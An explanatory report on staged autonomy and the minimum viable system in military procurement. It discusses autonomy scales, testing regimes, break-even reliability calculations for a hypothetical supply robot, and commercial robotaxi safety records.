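# Staged autonomy and the minimum viable system in military procurement

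## What staged autonomy is, and the terms it needs

An army can adopt self-driving supply trucks in stages. At first, each automated truck follows a lead truck driven by a soldier, and another soldier sits at the automated truck's wheel, ready to take over. Once the trucks have followed well for long enough, the army removes the soldiers from the automated trucks. Later, if their record supports it, the trucks drive without a lead truck too.

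In staged autonomy, the buyer fields a military system with little automation and adds more in steps, taking each step only when evidence from tests and use supports it. American convoy programmes have attempted parts of this procedure. A related idea, the minimum viable system, is the smallest version of a system that is worth using for one defined application. The buyer uses it to decide where to start, for example whether a truck that can only follow another truck is worth having. Staged autonomy is about when to go further. For the truck, the buyer would have to decide how much following, on which roads and with how few interventions by the soldier at the wheel, would justify running it with no one in the cab.

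An army could start with a minimal system without requiring evidence before it extends autonomy, or do the reverse. It could start small with automated trucks, then add automation on a fixed schedule regardless of how the trucks performed. Or it could start with a highly automated aircraft and require evidence for every extension. Both ideas assume that people can tell more autonomy from less, which is harder than it seems.

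### What counts as autonomy

Autonomy here means a system's capacity to carry out a task without continuous human control. This modest definition is close to the one in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". It counted any capability that people delegate to the machine, and noted that engineers first applied the word to the fly-ball governor, a mechanical device that regulated steam engines.

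Other writers define autonomy more strictly. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. It adds that the boundary is not sharp, and that a robot may plan its own path while a remote controller sets the goal. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in between, in which an autonomous system makes and carries out decisions without "full, direct human control".

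Under the strictest definition, a truck with a soldier at the wheel has no autonomy, so the definition excludes the early steps, which should provide most of the evidence for later ones. The modest definition includes them, but it makes "autonomous" alone convey almost nothing about a system until someone specifies which task it performs, where, and under whose supervision.

Autonomy also differs from artificial intelligence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of performing it. A follower truck, for example, might keep its distance using radar and fairly old control theory, without AI. The guidebook therefore concludes that testers can measure an AI component independently of any application but have to judge an autonomous system in its mission.

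### Three ways of grading it

The oldest of the well-known scales appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles, manipulator arms and sensors from a distance. Its ten levels describe how far a computer might share the work. In the scale's familiar wording, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

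The step from level 5 to level 6 matters because it changes what the machine does when its operator doesn't respond. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road and the truck's computer proposes to drive round it. At level 5 the truck waits until a soldier agrees. At level 6 it sets off after a few seconds unless a soldier objects. If an enemy is jamming the radio, the level 5 truck is stuck, while the level 6 truck sets off and nobody can stop it.

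The scale grades who has the final say on a decision but doesn't measure how many decisions there are. For road vehicles, most people now use a different scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, grades vehicles by how much of the "dynamic driving task" the automation performs on a sustained basis. The definition of that task, quoted in an explainer by the American standards institute, ANSI (2018), that now follows the 2021 edition, covers all the real-time operational and tactical functions of operating a vehicle in traffic. These include steering, braking and deciding when to overtake, but not choosing the destination.

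The six levels run as follows.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system does both; the human watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under set conditions; the human may look away but must take over on request |
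| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under set conditions and brings itself to a safe state if something fails |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever a human driver could |

A reseller's catalogue lists a newer edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026). Its summary describes Level 5 as automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive, so the idea has not changed.

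SAE Levels 3 and 4 depend on a second term, the operational design domain, which means the specific conditions under which a system is meant to work. A plainer phrase is "operating conditions", and for military purposes these must include terrain, weather, traffic, speed, communications and threat. An SAE level doesn't fully describe a system without them, because a shuttle on one fenced road and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4.

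SAE wrote its standard, J3016, for motor vehicles on roads, and it fits military machines loosely. Once the soldier has left the cab, the follower truck looks like Level 4 because nobody in it can take over. But a human at the head of the column still chooses the path and spots most of the hazards for it, and J3016 has no natural place for a driver in a different vehicle. Fisher and colleagues had a related difficulty when they adapted the levels to other kinds of machine. They had to add a grade, "low autonomy", for machines that do a simple job entirely alone, with no human ready to step in.

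The third scheme, set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a system's work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each class gets its own level of automation, so a system has a profile rather than a single number. A truck's sensors might scan the road with no human help and its software might identify obstacles almost as independently, while a soldier decides what to do about them and the truck then steers automatically. Two trucks with the same average level could have quite different profiles, and the differences would matter to anyone travelling behind them.

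The scheme is also useful for staging because Parasuraman and his co-authors consider how automation changes the work left to humans, as well as how it replaces some of it. They would therefore judge a proposed design first by its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. On this view, a soldier who has watched a truck steer itself for three months may be a less attentive and less skilled safety operator than when the programme started.

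Researchers dispute how well such models predict behaviour. In a reply to another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and are frustrated by the gap between prediction and observation. So the four classes are a good checklist for describing what a machine does, but a weaker basis for predicting how a crew will cope once the machine does it.

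### The Defense Science Board's objection

In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process", and in places called them counter-productive.

Part of the complaint was that Sheridan had meant his levels to describe how a human and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission, but later planners read them as stages of increasing difficulty and built development roadmaps from them. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of labour. An aircraft may hold its altitude unaided while one human points the camera and another interprets the pictures, so the aircraft as a whole has no single level. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, adds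 that the degree of autonomy can vary during a mission as a machine goes in and out of contact with its operators. A drone that loses its radio link and flies itself home becomes much more autonomous on any scale, without any upgrade.

The Board also objected to how such roadmaps affect design. When the milestone is a computer function, developers build that function and give less attention to the interfaces operators could use to check on the machine. In the Board's view, this produced brittle systems that needed extra people to cover the gaps. The Board reported that planners had expected uncrewed aircraft to fly about 20 simultaneous patrols for reconnaissance and target-finding, but demand rose to 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

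That example supports a warning about hidden costs better than it supports a case against levels. The Board itself attributed the trouble to demand that exceeded what the design allowed for, and a programme that never specified levels could have had the same problem. The Board also did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not, so its claim that levels cause brittle design should be given only the weight of experienced judgement.

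Instead of levels, the Board proposed three ways for designers to examine a system. The first is to ask which user a piece of automation serves, from the vehicle operator up to the mission commander. The second is to ask how the division of labour changes from launch through the main part of the mission to recovery. The third is to set out the trade-offs, such as between performing superbly in expected situations and coping with surprises, or between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it is out of date. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, opens with the Board's definition and framework, but the Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 still contains a chart of "levels of human interaction".

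The Board thought the Pentagon was neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, and automatic return to base when communications fail, so it was not arguing for going slowly. Its argument is compatible with staging, but not with a plan of the form "Level 2 this year, Level 4 by the end of the decade", in which the number is the objective. Hall likewise writes that a system's level of autonomy is not a goal in itself. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue that many tasks do not need high autonomy, and that the best arrangement often mixes automatic and human control.

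The term "level of autonomy" can still be used despite this criticism if it means how much of a task the system does itself under stated conditions and supervision. But an official who has to approve a change to what a truck may do also needs to know whether the change is an extension and, if so, what it extends.

### Four directions for a step

A step is one approved extension of what a system may do, where it may do it, or how little supervision it needs. For convenience, this report sorts steps along four dimensions. The sorting has no official standing, but each part of it has a precedent in the schemes above.

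A step can change the functions automated, as when a truck that already keeps its distance from the leader begins to steer itself around a stalled vehicle. It can change the operating conditions, as when an army that has approved the truck for dry roads by day approves it for night driving or for dust. It can change the supervision, by moving the safety operator from the cab to a vehicle behind, or by having one soldier watch five trucks instead of one. It can also change the harm the system can do. Carrying fuel instead of water, or driving twice as fast, makes the truck's worst possible accident far worse, even if the software stays the same.

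Harm is treated separately because it can increase while the other three stay the same. American weapons policy reflects the same concern. Instead of using a scale of levels, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, as quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook. If an operator has selected the targets, the system is only semi-autonomous. An unarmed truck could drive itself across a continent without meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

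A little notation makes it clear why "higher" and "lower" fail as a single ladder. Let $F$ be the set of functions a system may perform by itself, $C$ the set of conditions in which it may perform them, $s$ the amount of human supervision, and $h$ the worst harm it could do. One approval clearly extends another when

$$F \subseteq F', \quad C \subseteq C', \quad s' \le s, \quad h' \ge h,$$

with at least one of the four actually changing. Mathematicians call this a partial order: some pairs stand in it and others cannot be compared at all. Even a single dimension may refuse to line up, since permission to drive at night in clear air neither contains nor is contained in permission to drive by day in dust.

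Two real kinds of machine to compare are Phalanx and a supply truck that travels without a crew or a leader. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles at close range. Hall lists it among the autonomous defences that the United States already has, and notes that American forces have for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously.

| Dimension | Phalanx | Supply truck without crew or leader |
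|---|---|---|
| Functions automated | Finding, assessing and firing on a target | The whole driving task |
| Operating conditions | The air close to one ship | Approved roads, possibly with civilian traffic |
| Supervision | A crew on board switches it on and can stop it | A distant monitor, perhaps none for long stretches |
| Harm within reach | Gunfire, which could hit a friendly aircraft | A collision |

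Phalanx makes the more serious decision, but it does so in a small, fairly uniform area with people nearby. The truck makes thousands of individually trivial decisions, among things its designers never saw and with nobody nearby. Phalanx is the autonomous system under Directive 3000.09, but the truck is the more autonomous of the two if the measure is lack of supervision. Any single scale that ranks them depends on an implicit judgment about how to weigh supervision against harm, and it would be better to debate that judgment openly.

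Programmes can also trade one dimension against another. Fisher and colleagues separate the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much functionality the autonomous capabilities cover, and observe that a machine with a narrower scope may manage a higher level. They suggest that designers of many existing systems have set the scope with this in mind. An army can make a similar trade with operating conditions, for example by taking the soldier out of a truck's cab and, on the same day, confining the truck to a closed military road. This reduces supervision but also narrows the conditions, so there is no general answer to whether it is a step up. The evidence it needs differs from the evidence for removing the soldier on public roads, and an approval that records only "driverless operation" would not distinguish the two cases.

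### Testing, and the programme around it

Military buyers get their evidence from a fairly settled set of tests. In developmental testing, engineers establish whether the system meets its technical requirements and where it breaks. This testing should start while officials are still writing those requirements, so that they write measurable ones. For a follower truck, engineers might use a test track, a set speed and a measured amount of dust, and log how much the gap to the leader varies. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions to establish whether they can do the job with it. For the same truck, that would mean a transport company running supplies at night on too little sleep. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, Pentagon rules require both, along with live-fire testing, in which testers use real munitions to find out how well a system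 survives attack or how lethal it is.

Traditionally, the manufacturer tests first, then the government's engineers, then the operational testers, and each finishes before the next begins. The guidebook calls this the "waterfall" and recommends replacing it with testing that overlaps and continues after fielding. Staged autonomy makes something like this unavoidable, because taking the soldier out of a truck that passed its operational test with one in the cab changes the system that was tested. Directive 3000.09 already has a similar rule for weapons. After the initial operational test, each new or revised operating state of the system gets additional testing tailored to that state, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs. The directive's principles are not binding for autonomous systems that are not weapons, but the guidebook recommends them for those systems too.

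The guidebook, however, excludes the automation of tasks on human-operated systems. A truck with a soldier at the wheel could plausibly count as such a system, and the first stage of a staged programme would then fall outside the guidance meant for the later ones. That would be unfortunate, since the guidebook also notes that taking the human out of control moves responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester, who would want good records from the period when a human was still at the wheel.

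Field experience does not replace such records. The Defense Science Board found that in the wars before its report, urgent demand led the military to bypass the formal test process for autonomous technologies, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The technologies saw a great deal of use, but the lessons did not reliably reach the people designing the next version, so the Board recommended arrangements to ensure that they did.

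All this testing takes place inside an acquisition programme, which is a funded effort, under a responsible manager, to develop, buy and support a system that meets a stated military need. Senior officials review the programme at set points and decide whether it may enter the next phase. Under the American rules as Hall described them in 2017, the sponsor of a new weapon first had to identify what autonomous capability it required and weigh the hazard against the benefit, and an initial assurance of weapon safety had to be complete before full engineering development. This structure suits a ship or a gun, whose main properties are fixed when it leaves the factory. The Defense Science Board complained that hardware dominated the traditional milestones even though autonomy is mostly software. It urged the services to separate the autonomy software from the vehicle so that they could upgrade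 one without replacing the other. Staging largely depends on that separation, because the army keeps its trucks for decades while changing what they are allowed to do.

### Where the idea comes from

Little of this is new. In the early days of computer control, engineers working on undersea machines were already advised to add modest computer aid to remotely operated equipment, leave perception and higher planning to people, and expect the computer's share to grow over the years. In the early 2000s the Pentagon made "evolutionary acquisition" its preferred strategy, under which a programme delivers a usable capability in increments, with later improvements expected from the outset. Soldiers train by a similar method called "crawl, walk, run", in which a unit does a drill slowly, then faster, then under realistic conditions, moving on when it has mastered the easier form. Staged autonomy combines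 the increments of evolutionary acquisition with the training method's requirement to demonstrate performance before moving on. The word "viable" comes from software firms, where Eric Ries popularised the "minimum viable product" around 2010 as the version of a product that lets a company learn the most about its customers for the least effort. The term applies only loosely to military equipment, because a software firm can count a first version that hardly works as a success if it learns that nobody wanted the product, while a transport company that receives a minimum viable truck still has to deliver water with it.

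## Defining the smallest workable system for a task

Officials, engineers and manufacturers use several phrases for the smallest acceptable system, including the software firms' "minimum viable product". The phrases differ in what is kept small and who has to accept the result. An army that confuses them may use a test article in combat as though it were finished equipment.

### A family of similar terms

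The US Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), an instruction on buying custom military software, distinguishes a "minimum viable product" from a "minimum viable capability release". The product is an early version with basic capabilities, which users try out so that their comments can shape the scope, requirements and design. The release is the first set of features that is fit for an operational environment and valuable to the people who work there. If the product is good enough for operations, it becomes the release. Otherwise the programme has to define a separate release and, for ordinary applications, deploy it within a year of first committing funds. Software embedded in a vehicle or weapon, such as a supply truck's driving software, follows the schedule of that vehicle or weapon instead.

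The instruction was still in force in September 2026. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which the same department issued under its new name, the US Department of War, cites the instruction as the basis of the preferred process for all the department's software acquisition.

Even a capability release with few features takes a good deal of engineering. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) points out that fielded software has to be safe, secure and easy to upgrade, which requires a lot of design and verification before the first release. Using models of past military projects, its analysts estimate that a release finished in under a year is unlikely to exceed about 28,000 equivalent lines of code, a unit that gives reused code less weight than new code. Under staged autonomy, the smallest workable truck also needs a data recorder. A driver wouldn't miss it, but without it the army would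 have little evidence for extending the truck's autonomy.

*Minimum Viable Autonomy*, an essay in the newsletter Cobots, is about autonomy rather than features. It suggests that the phrase may have first appeared in a 2020 report by an Aviation Week publication on Reliable Robotics, which was automating a Cessna Caravan cargo plane. There it meant dividing the problem into "bite-sized chunks" that the company could get certified, so a chunk was viable if the regulator could approve it.

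The essay defines the minimum viable system as the least autonomous capability that enables a system to complete its mission effectively and reliably. An earlier definition, near the start of the essay, required only that the system perform its tasks. The later definition is better because a robot can perform its task by driving a track perfectly, yet fail in its mission by stopping where nobody can safely unload it. The essay argues that autonomy should be kept to a minimum because a more autonomous machine has more possible behaviours, which can leave its users with more stress and less control. It presents this argument as conceptual, reports no trials and gives no figure for "reliably".

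Kazakevich and Joiner (2026), in *Agile framework for minimum viable capabilities in traditionally linear engineering acquisition cultures*, adapt the minimum viable product to large defence projects. They borrow the term "minimum viable capability" from Binder, who thought the minimum viable product suited little beyond pure software. A minimum viable capability is one aspect of a product, which engineers link to a measure of effectiveness. Kazakevich and Joiner define a minimum viable product as a set of these capabilities, each at a percentage of its final goal that engineers, customers and users agree on. The percentages rise as the work moves from simulation to test bench to the real platform. For a truck, the parties might require the full final braking performance but only half the final speed before the first drive on a real road.

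In one of its two meanings, "minimum deployable capability" is a milestone. UK defence procurement minister James Cartlidge introduced it in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Procurement Minister oral statement on the Integrated Procurement Model* (2024) to replace "initial" and "full operating capability" for programmes that field a first version and then improve it. Defense News' *UK refocuses on spiral development as key to successful programs* (2024) explained that new equipment would reach this milestone when the military received it.

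Manufacturers use "minimum deployable capability" to mean something closer to a business model. According to Shephard's *Ukraine war drives ‘minimum deployable capability’ doctrine in uncrewed systems development*, a trade-press article from June 2026, a growing number of developers are adopting it as a core approach. The article's example is Syos Aerospace, a British and New Zealand maker of uncrewed vehicles, whose chief executive, Sam Vye, described the approach as meeting the requirement in large numbers, with a robust supply chain and at the lowest price. Vye was describing his own company's products, so his account is weak evidence of a doctrine. It also doesn't mention autonomy, and a cheap boat under continuous remote control could fit his description.

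Several of these schemes express "enough" as a percentage. Cartlidge wanted 60–80% of what was possible, and Kazakevich and Joiner report a proposal to bring Australian equipment into service at 80–85% of its minimum viable capability. Such figures don't show which part is missing. A truck with 85% of its planned functions may still be useless on a track where lanes get blocked if it can't reverse out of them. Giving each capability its own measure of effectiveness helps, provided somebody also decides which capabilities the mission needs.

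| Term | What it keeps small | Who has to find it viable |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product (software firms) | Effort spent on learning about customers | The developer |
| Minimum viable product (Pentagon) | Features in a version for comment | The developer and the users who try it |
| Minimum viable capability release | Features in the first operational version | The troops who depend on it |
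| Minimum viable autonomy (2020 usage) | The part of the problem put forward for approval | The regulator |
| Minimum viable autonomy (Cobots essay) | Autonomous capability | The people responsible for the mission |
| Minimum viable capability | The level of each capability at each phase | Engineers, customers and users, by agreement |
| Minimum deployable capability (Britain) | What equipment can do at handover | The armed forces |
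| Minimum deployable capability (Syos) | Price per machine | A buyer who needs large numbers |

A minimum viable system has to meet the standard of a capability release because troops will depend on it, and it should have no more autonomy than the application needs. Its price matters partly because it affects what troops do when the machine breaks down.

### From a mission to a starting point

In a hypothetical case, two soldiers drive supplies from a base to an outpost and back every night, which exposes both of them to attack for an hour. The army wonders whether a robot could do the job.

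Planners should start by defining the mission without specifying a robot, for example "Deliver 300 kilograms to the outpost before dawn, with less soldier exposure than now." "Operate an autonomous resupply vehicle" doesn't work as a mission because it makes an autonomous vehicle necessary by definition. The mission also determines the measures used in every later step, which here are kilograms delivered and soldier-hours of exposure.

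Next they split the mission into tasks: loading, driving, avoiding people and obstacles, finding the drop-off point, unloading and coming back. The list should include things the soldiers do without thinking, such as moving a branch off the track or answering a sentry's challenge. Buyers can often obtain the functions that perform these tasks separately. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies that develop autonomous functions as modules and fit them to many platforms, from small drones to gun turrets on ground vehicles.

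The planners then look for the smallest group of tasks whose automation would bring any net benefit. They have to assess the tasks together. If the vehicle steers itself but a soldier still has to sit in it and brake, that soldier is just as exposed as before. Automating the braking as well doesn't help if the soldier stays on board to watch for people. Most of the benefit arrives at once, when no remaining task keeps a soldier on the vehicle. Loading and unloading can stay manual because there are already people at both ends. Teleoperation would also get the soldiers off the vehicle, so the smallest workable system might not need to drive itself.

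The planners first have to define the operating conditions, because these determine whether teleoperation is enough. If the enemy jams radio links along the track, a remotely driven vehicle stops halfway, so the smallest useful system has to include some autonomous driving. Narrower conditions make the system easier to build but less useful. If the planners exclude wet ground and the track is wet one night in three, soldiers still have to drive a third of the trips, and the army has to keep their crewed vehicle.

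The next part of the definition is the lowest acceptable reliability. A tester can't measure a system against "as reliable as possible", and "as reliable as a soldier" may be too strict or too lenient, depending on how serious a failure would be.

### A break-even calculation

The manual delivery exposes two soldiers for one hour each, or 2 soldier-hours. Suppose recovering a robot that fails on the way takes four soldiers two hours, or 8 soldier-hours of exposure. If the robot fails on a fraction $p$ of its trips, its average exposure per trip is $8p$. This equals the exposure from manual delivery when $8p = 2$, a failure rate of 25%.

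Now suppose that an operator has to leave cover for half an hour on every trip to watch the robot over the worst stretch. The average exposure becomes $0.5 + 8p$, and the break-even rate falls to 18.75%. In general, if manual delivery costs $m$ soldier-hours, each robot trip costs $a$ whatever happens, and a recovery costs $r$, the robot breaks even at

$$p^* = \frac{m - a}{r}.$$

All these numbers are invented, but the way they respond to one another is instructive.

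| Share of robot trips that fail | Average exposure, no operator exposed | Average exposure, operator exposed for half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 soldier-hours | 0.9 soldier-hours |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 18.75% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2.9 |

At a 10% failure rate, the robot cuts exposure by 60% if nobody has to go out with it and by 35% if the operator does. If two safety operators ride along for the full hour, $a$ equals $m$ and the break-even failure rate is zero, so even a robot that never fails doesn't reduce exposure.

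The 25% figure is probably too high. It holds only if the recovery party takes the supplies on to the outpost. If two soldiers have to make a separate delivery after each failure, each failure takes 10 soldier-hours and the limits drop to 20% and 15%. The calculation also gives every hour of exposure the same weight, although four soldiers working around a stranded robot are a better target than two in a moving vehicle. If an hour of recovery were twice as dangerous as an hour of driving, the original limits would halve.

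The best argument for Vye's version of minimum deployable capability is that a low price lowers the reliability an army needs. If the robot is cheap enough, the commander can leave some of the failed robots where they stopped. If troops recovered only half of them, the average labor per failure would fall to 4 soldier-hours and the break-even rate would rise to 50%, provided that the outpost could do without the lost supplies.

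The planners also need a separate and much stricter limit for failures that injure people, because soldier-hours don't account for that harm. A robot that gets stuck and a robot that runs over a sentry have both failed, but nobody would accept the second outcome on a quarter of trips, or even on one trip in a thousand. A robot has to meet both limits, and it will usually be harder to show that it meets the limit on injuries.

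### When usefulness and evidence do not meet

The last step of the derivation is to check whether the army can demonstrate the reliability it has asked for. It could show in a few dozen trips that a robot gets stranded on fewer than a quarter of them, but it could need millions of kilometres of driving to show that the robot almost never kills anyone.

A system needs enough autonomy to be useful, but no more than the available evidence can support. If it has too little, soldiers remain so involved that the machine saves them no effort. A system with more autonomy than the evidence supports might be good enough, but nobody can show that it is. In Williams and Scharre's NATO volume, Theunissen and Suarez favor keeping a human decision-maker in navigation partly because engineers find it hard to meet extreme reliability requirements for complex safety-critical functions and to prove that they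 have met them.

Because autonomy can't be measured on a single scale, the two bounds are sets. Let $U$ be the set of configurations that would be useful, where a configuration specifies the functions, operating conditions, supervision and possible harm. Let $E$ be the set for which the army can obtain enough evidence. A minimum viable system is a smallest member of $U \cap E$, one that the army can't reduce further without leaving the set. There may be several, because some configurations can't be ranked against each other.

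Sometimes $U \cap E$ is empty because the least autonomy that would be useful exceeds the most that evidence can support. This could easily happen with the invented robot. With one safety operator on board for the whole hour, the army needs less evidence that the robot is safe, because the operator can stop it before it hits anyone. But most of the robot's possible benefit depends on removing that operator. Without the operator, the software has to recognise a sentry in the dark by itself, and the army may have no good evidence that it can.

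When that happens, the army has no starting point for this application and shouldn't send the robot to the outpost, but it can change the application. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine who researches the law of targeting, argues in Williams and Scharre's volume that a weapon "does not have to be perfect" as long as it suits the situation in which commanders use it. Commanders can shorten the operation, choose a less cluttered area or establish a perimeter to keep the situation from changing. The same measures would work for a supply robot. If soldiers at the outpost keep everyone off the track between two and three in the morning, the robot has far less need to recognise people. The planners would then have to repeat the break-even calculation, because the soldiers who guard the track may be exposed too.

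Roorda also notes that a more sophisticated weapon may face tighter restrictions, because its commander understands less about how it would respond. So adding capabilities to a machine can reduce what people will let it do, even though it could do more in principle. An engineer trying to close the gap between usefulness and evidence may do better to remove functions.

The robot can also be useful at a higher failure rate if it is easier to recover, for example because a second robot can tow it or the troops can wait for daylight to fetch it. Easier recovery does not change the limit on injuries.

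The army can also gather evidence somewhere the robot doesn't have to be useful, such as a training area. Under the US Department of Defense's distinction, the robot would then be a minimum viable product, which is built so that its developers can learn from it. The outpost wouldn't run short of water if the robot failed.

A first version that saves nothing may still be worth fielding if its record makes a much better second version possible, since a training area will never reproduce everything on a real track. But soldiers at the outpost would then be accepting extra work, and perhaps extra danger, for the sake of soldiers who receive the robot in three years. A commander might agree to that for forty trips. If so, the programme should count the evidence as the benefit, fix the number of trips beforehand and stop when it reaches that number. In an emergency, a commander may also use an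 unproven robot because the alternative is worse. That can be the right decision, but it is a gamble, and success doesn't show that the robot met the standard in advance.

### Swarms, teams and robots left in the shed

Some machines are viable only in groups. In a comment under *Minimum Viable Autonomy*, a reader asks whether reliability should apply to each platform or to the whole system, since a swarm can be reliable even if its members are not. Suppose a patrol needs one picture of a bridge and each scouting drone has a 60% chance of returning one. Three drones have a $1 - 0.4^3$, or 93.6%, chance of returning at least one picture if their failures are independent, but often they won't be. If enemy jamming stops every drone on one day in five, the chance falls to about 75%, and adding drones can never raise it above 80%.

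The definition covers this case if the system is the group and the specification includes its minimum size. Testing one drone then can't establish that the group works, and an army can't start with one drone and add the others later. The army could still begin with three drones in clear weather and extend the operating conditions from there.

A swarm of unreliable machines is viable only where troops can leave the failed ones behind. If three delivery robots with the same 40% failure rate set out together, an average of 1.2 will fail. Recovering them at 8 soldier-hours each takes 9.6 soldier-hours, nearly five times the exposure of the manual delivery.

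The opposite problem is a component that works well alone but badly in a team. For example, a truck that brakes hard whenever its sensors show something ahead is slow but safe by itself. In a column, the truck behind may hit it each time dust triggers the brakes. Similarly, a robot that gives its operator five seconds' warning before handing back control may leave too little time for someone who is watching six robots, even if that is enough for someone watching one. Even without such interactions, if five trucks each have an independent 95% chance of completing a trip, all five will arrive only 77% of the time.

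Kazakevich and Joiner describe a real project with a related problem. A supplier was developing a new system to control actuation mechanisms on ships, and the customer assumed that writing the requirements would take little effort because the supplier had already delivered many components for the same application. To save time, the project skipped its planned prototype. Engineers then found incompatible digital interfaces during detailed design, manufacture and even acceptance tests, and the system arrived three months late and well over budget. Kazakevich and Joiner think that early simulation and a bench prototype would probably have exposed the mismatches. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they made it in hindsight and the project never used their method, so it doesn't test the method. For a minimum viable system, the lesson is to set the reliability requirement for the smallest group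 that will operate together, including its people.

A minimal version can also meet every calculated requirement and still go unused because the troops would rather drive. The US Department of Defense instruction defines operational acceptance as a unit's decision to use the software, and it requires users to judge at least once a year whether the improvement has been worth the investment. If a unit stops using the robot in the second week, that judgement could come almost a year later. A better check for a staged programme would be to give a unit the robot, let it keep its old vehicle, and count how often it chooses each.

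Partial abandonment is harder to spot and distorts the evidence more. Suppose the invented robot fails on 5% of dry nights and 40% of wet ones, and half the nights are wet. If soldiers used it every night, it would fail 22.5% of the time, just inside the 25% limit. But they soon learn to leave it behind when it rains, so its recorded failure rate is 5%. An official who reads only that record might conclude the robot is ready for a harder route.

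The soldiers are right to drive on wet nights and use the robot on dry ones. On a wet night, the robot takes an average of 3.2 soldier-hours, compared with 2 for driving. On a dry night, it takes 0.4. They have found that the smallest workable system is a robot for dry nights, and the army should correct the operating conditions to match.

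## Why a military system might start below its commercial counterpart

The DEVCOM Analysis Center studies the reliability of US Army equipment. In Mobility Engineering's *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023), its analysts described the difficulties the Army would face in moving to self-driving vehicles. They expected AI to produce systems that combine human, machine and autonomous controllers in complicated ways, and thought limited testing would make these difficulties worse. They cited Tesla's recall of more than 300,000 cars that, under software control, might drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely at a stop sign. That software needed a driver to supervise it, so the example also shows that a low level of autonomy can be unsafe.

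The analysts' abstract and introduction describe these problems but don't recommend that the Army start at a lower level than commercial operators. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) does recommend a lower start, with "minimally manned" convoys as an interim step toward trucks without crews. Frederick (2024) comes close to the same view in *A Safety Reasoning Copilot Design for Future Uncrewed Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, writing that direct human control, on board or by teleoperation, is still the expected way to ensure safety in complex settings such as intersections and congested terrain.

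The fuller argument is reconstructed from remarks by Army officials, engineers and people who think the Army is too cautious. In outline, it is that an army should start with less autonomy than a taxi company because it faces harder conditions, has less evidence and more to lose, and already employs people who could supervise.

### What commercial vehicles can do in late 2026

Commercial self-driving now works well for taxis, which was not the case a few years ago. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, according to company figures in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury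 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap too wide to be luck. Waymo produces the figures itself, and because it decides where it operates, they don't show how its cars would perform on the roads it avoids.

Waymo's robotaxi service is also large. The company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 and now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state utilities regulator data described in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

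In November, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian press report, three of the cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and another tried the next day to get round police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. A spokesman for the department called the cars' freeway driving an immediate threat to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo's excellent average had hidden this weakness in one set of conditions. The company suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets and returned to human supervision on freeways, where it continued its tests with specialists at the wheel.

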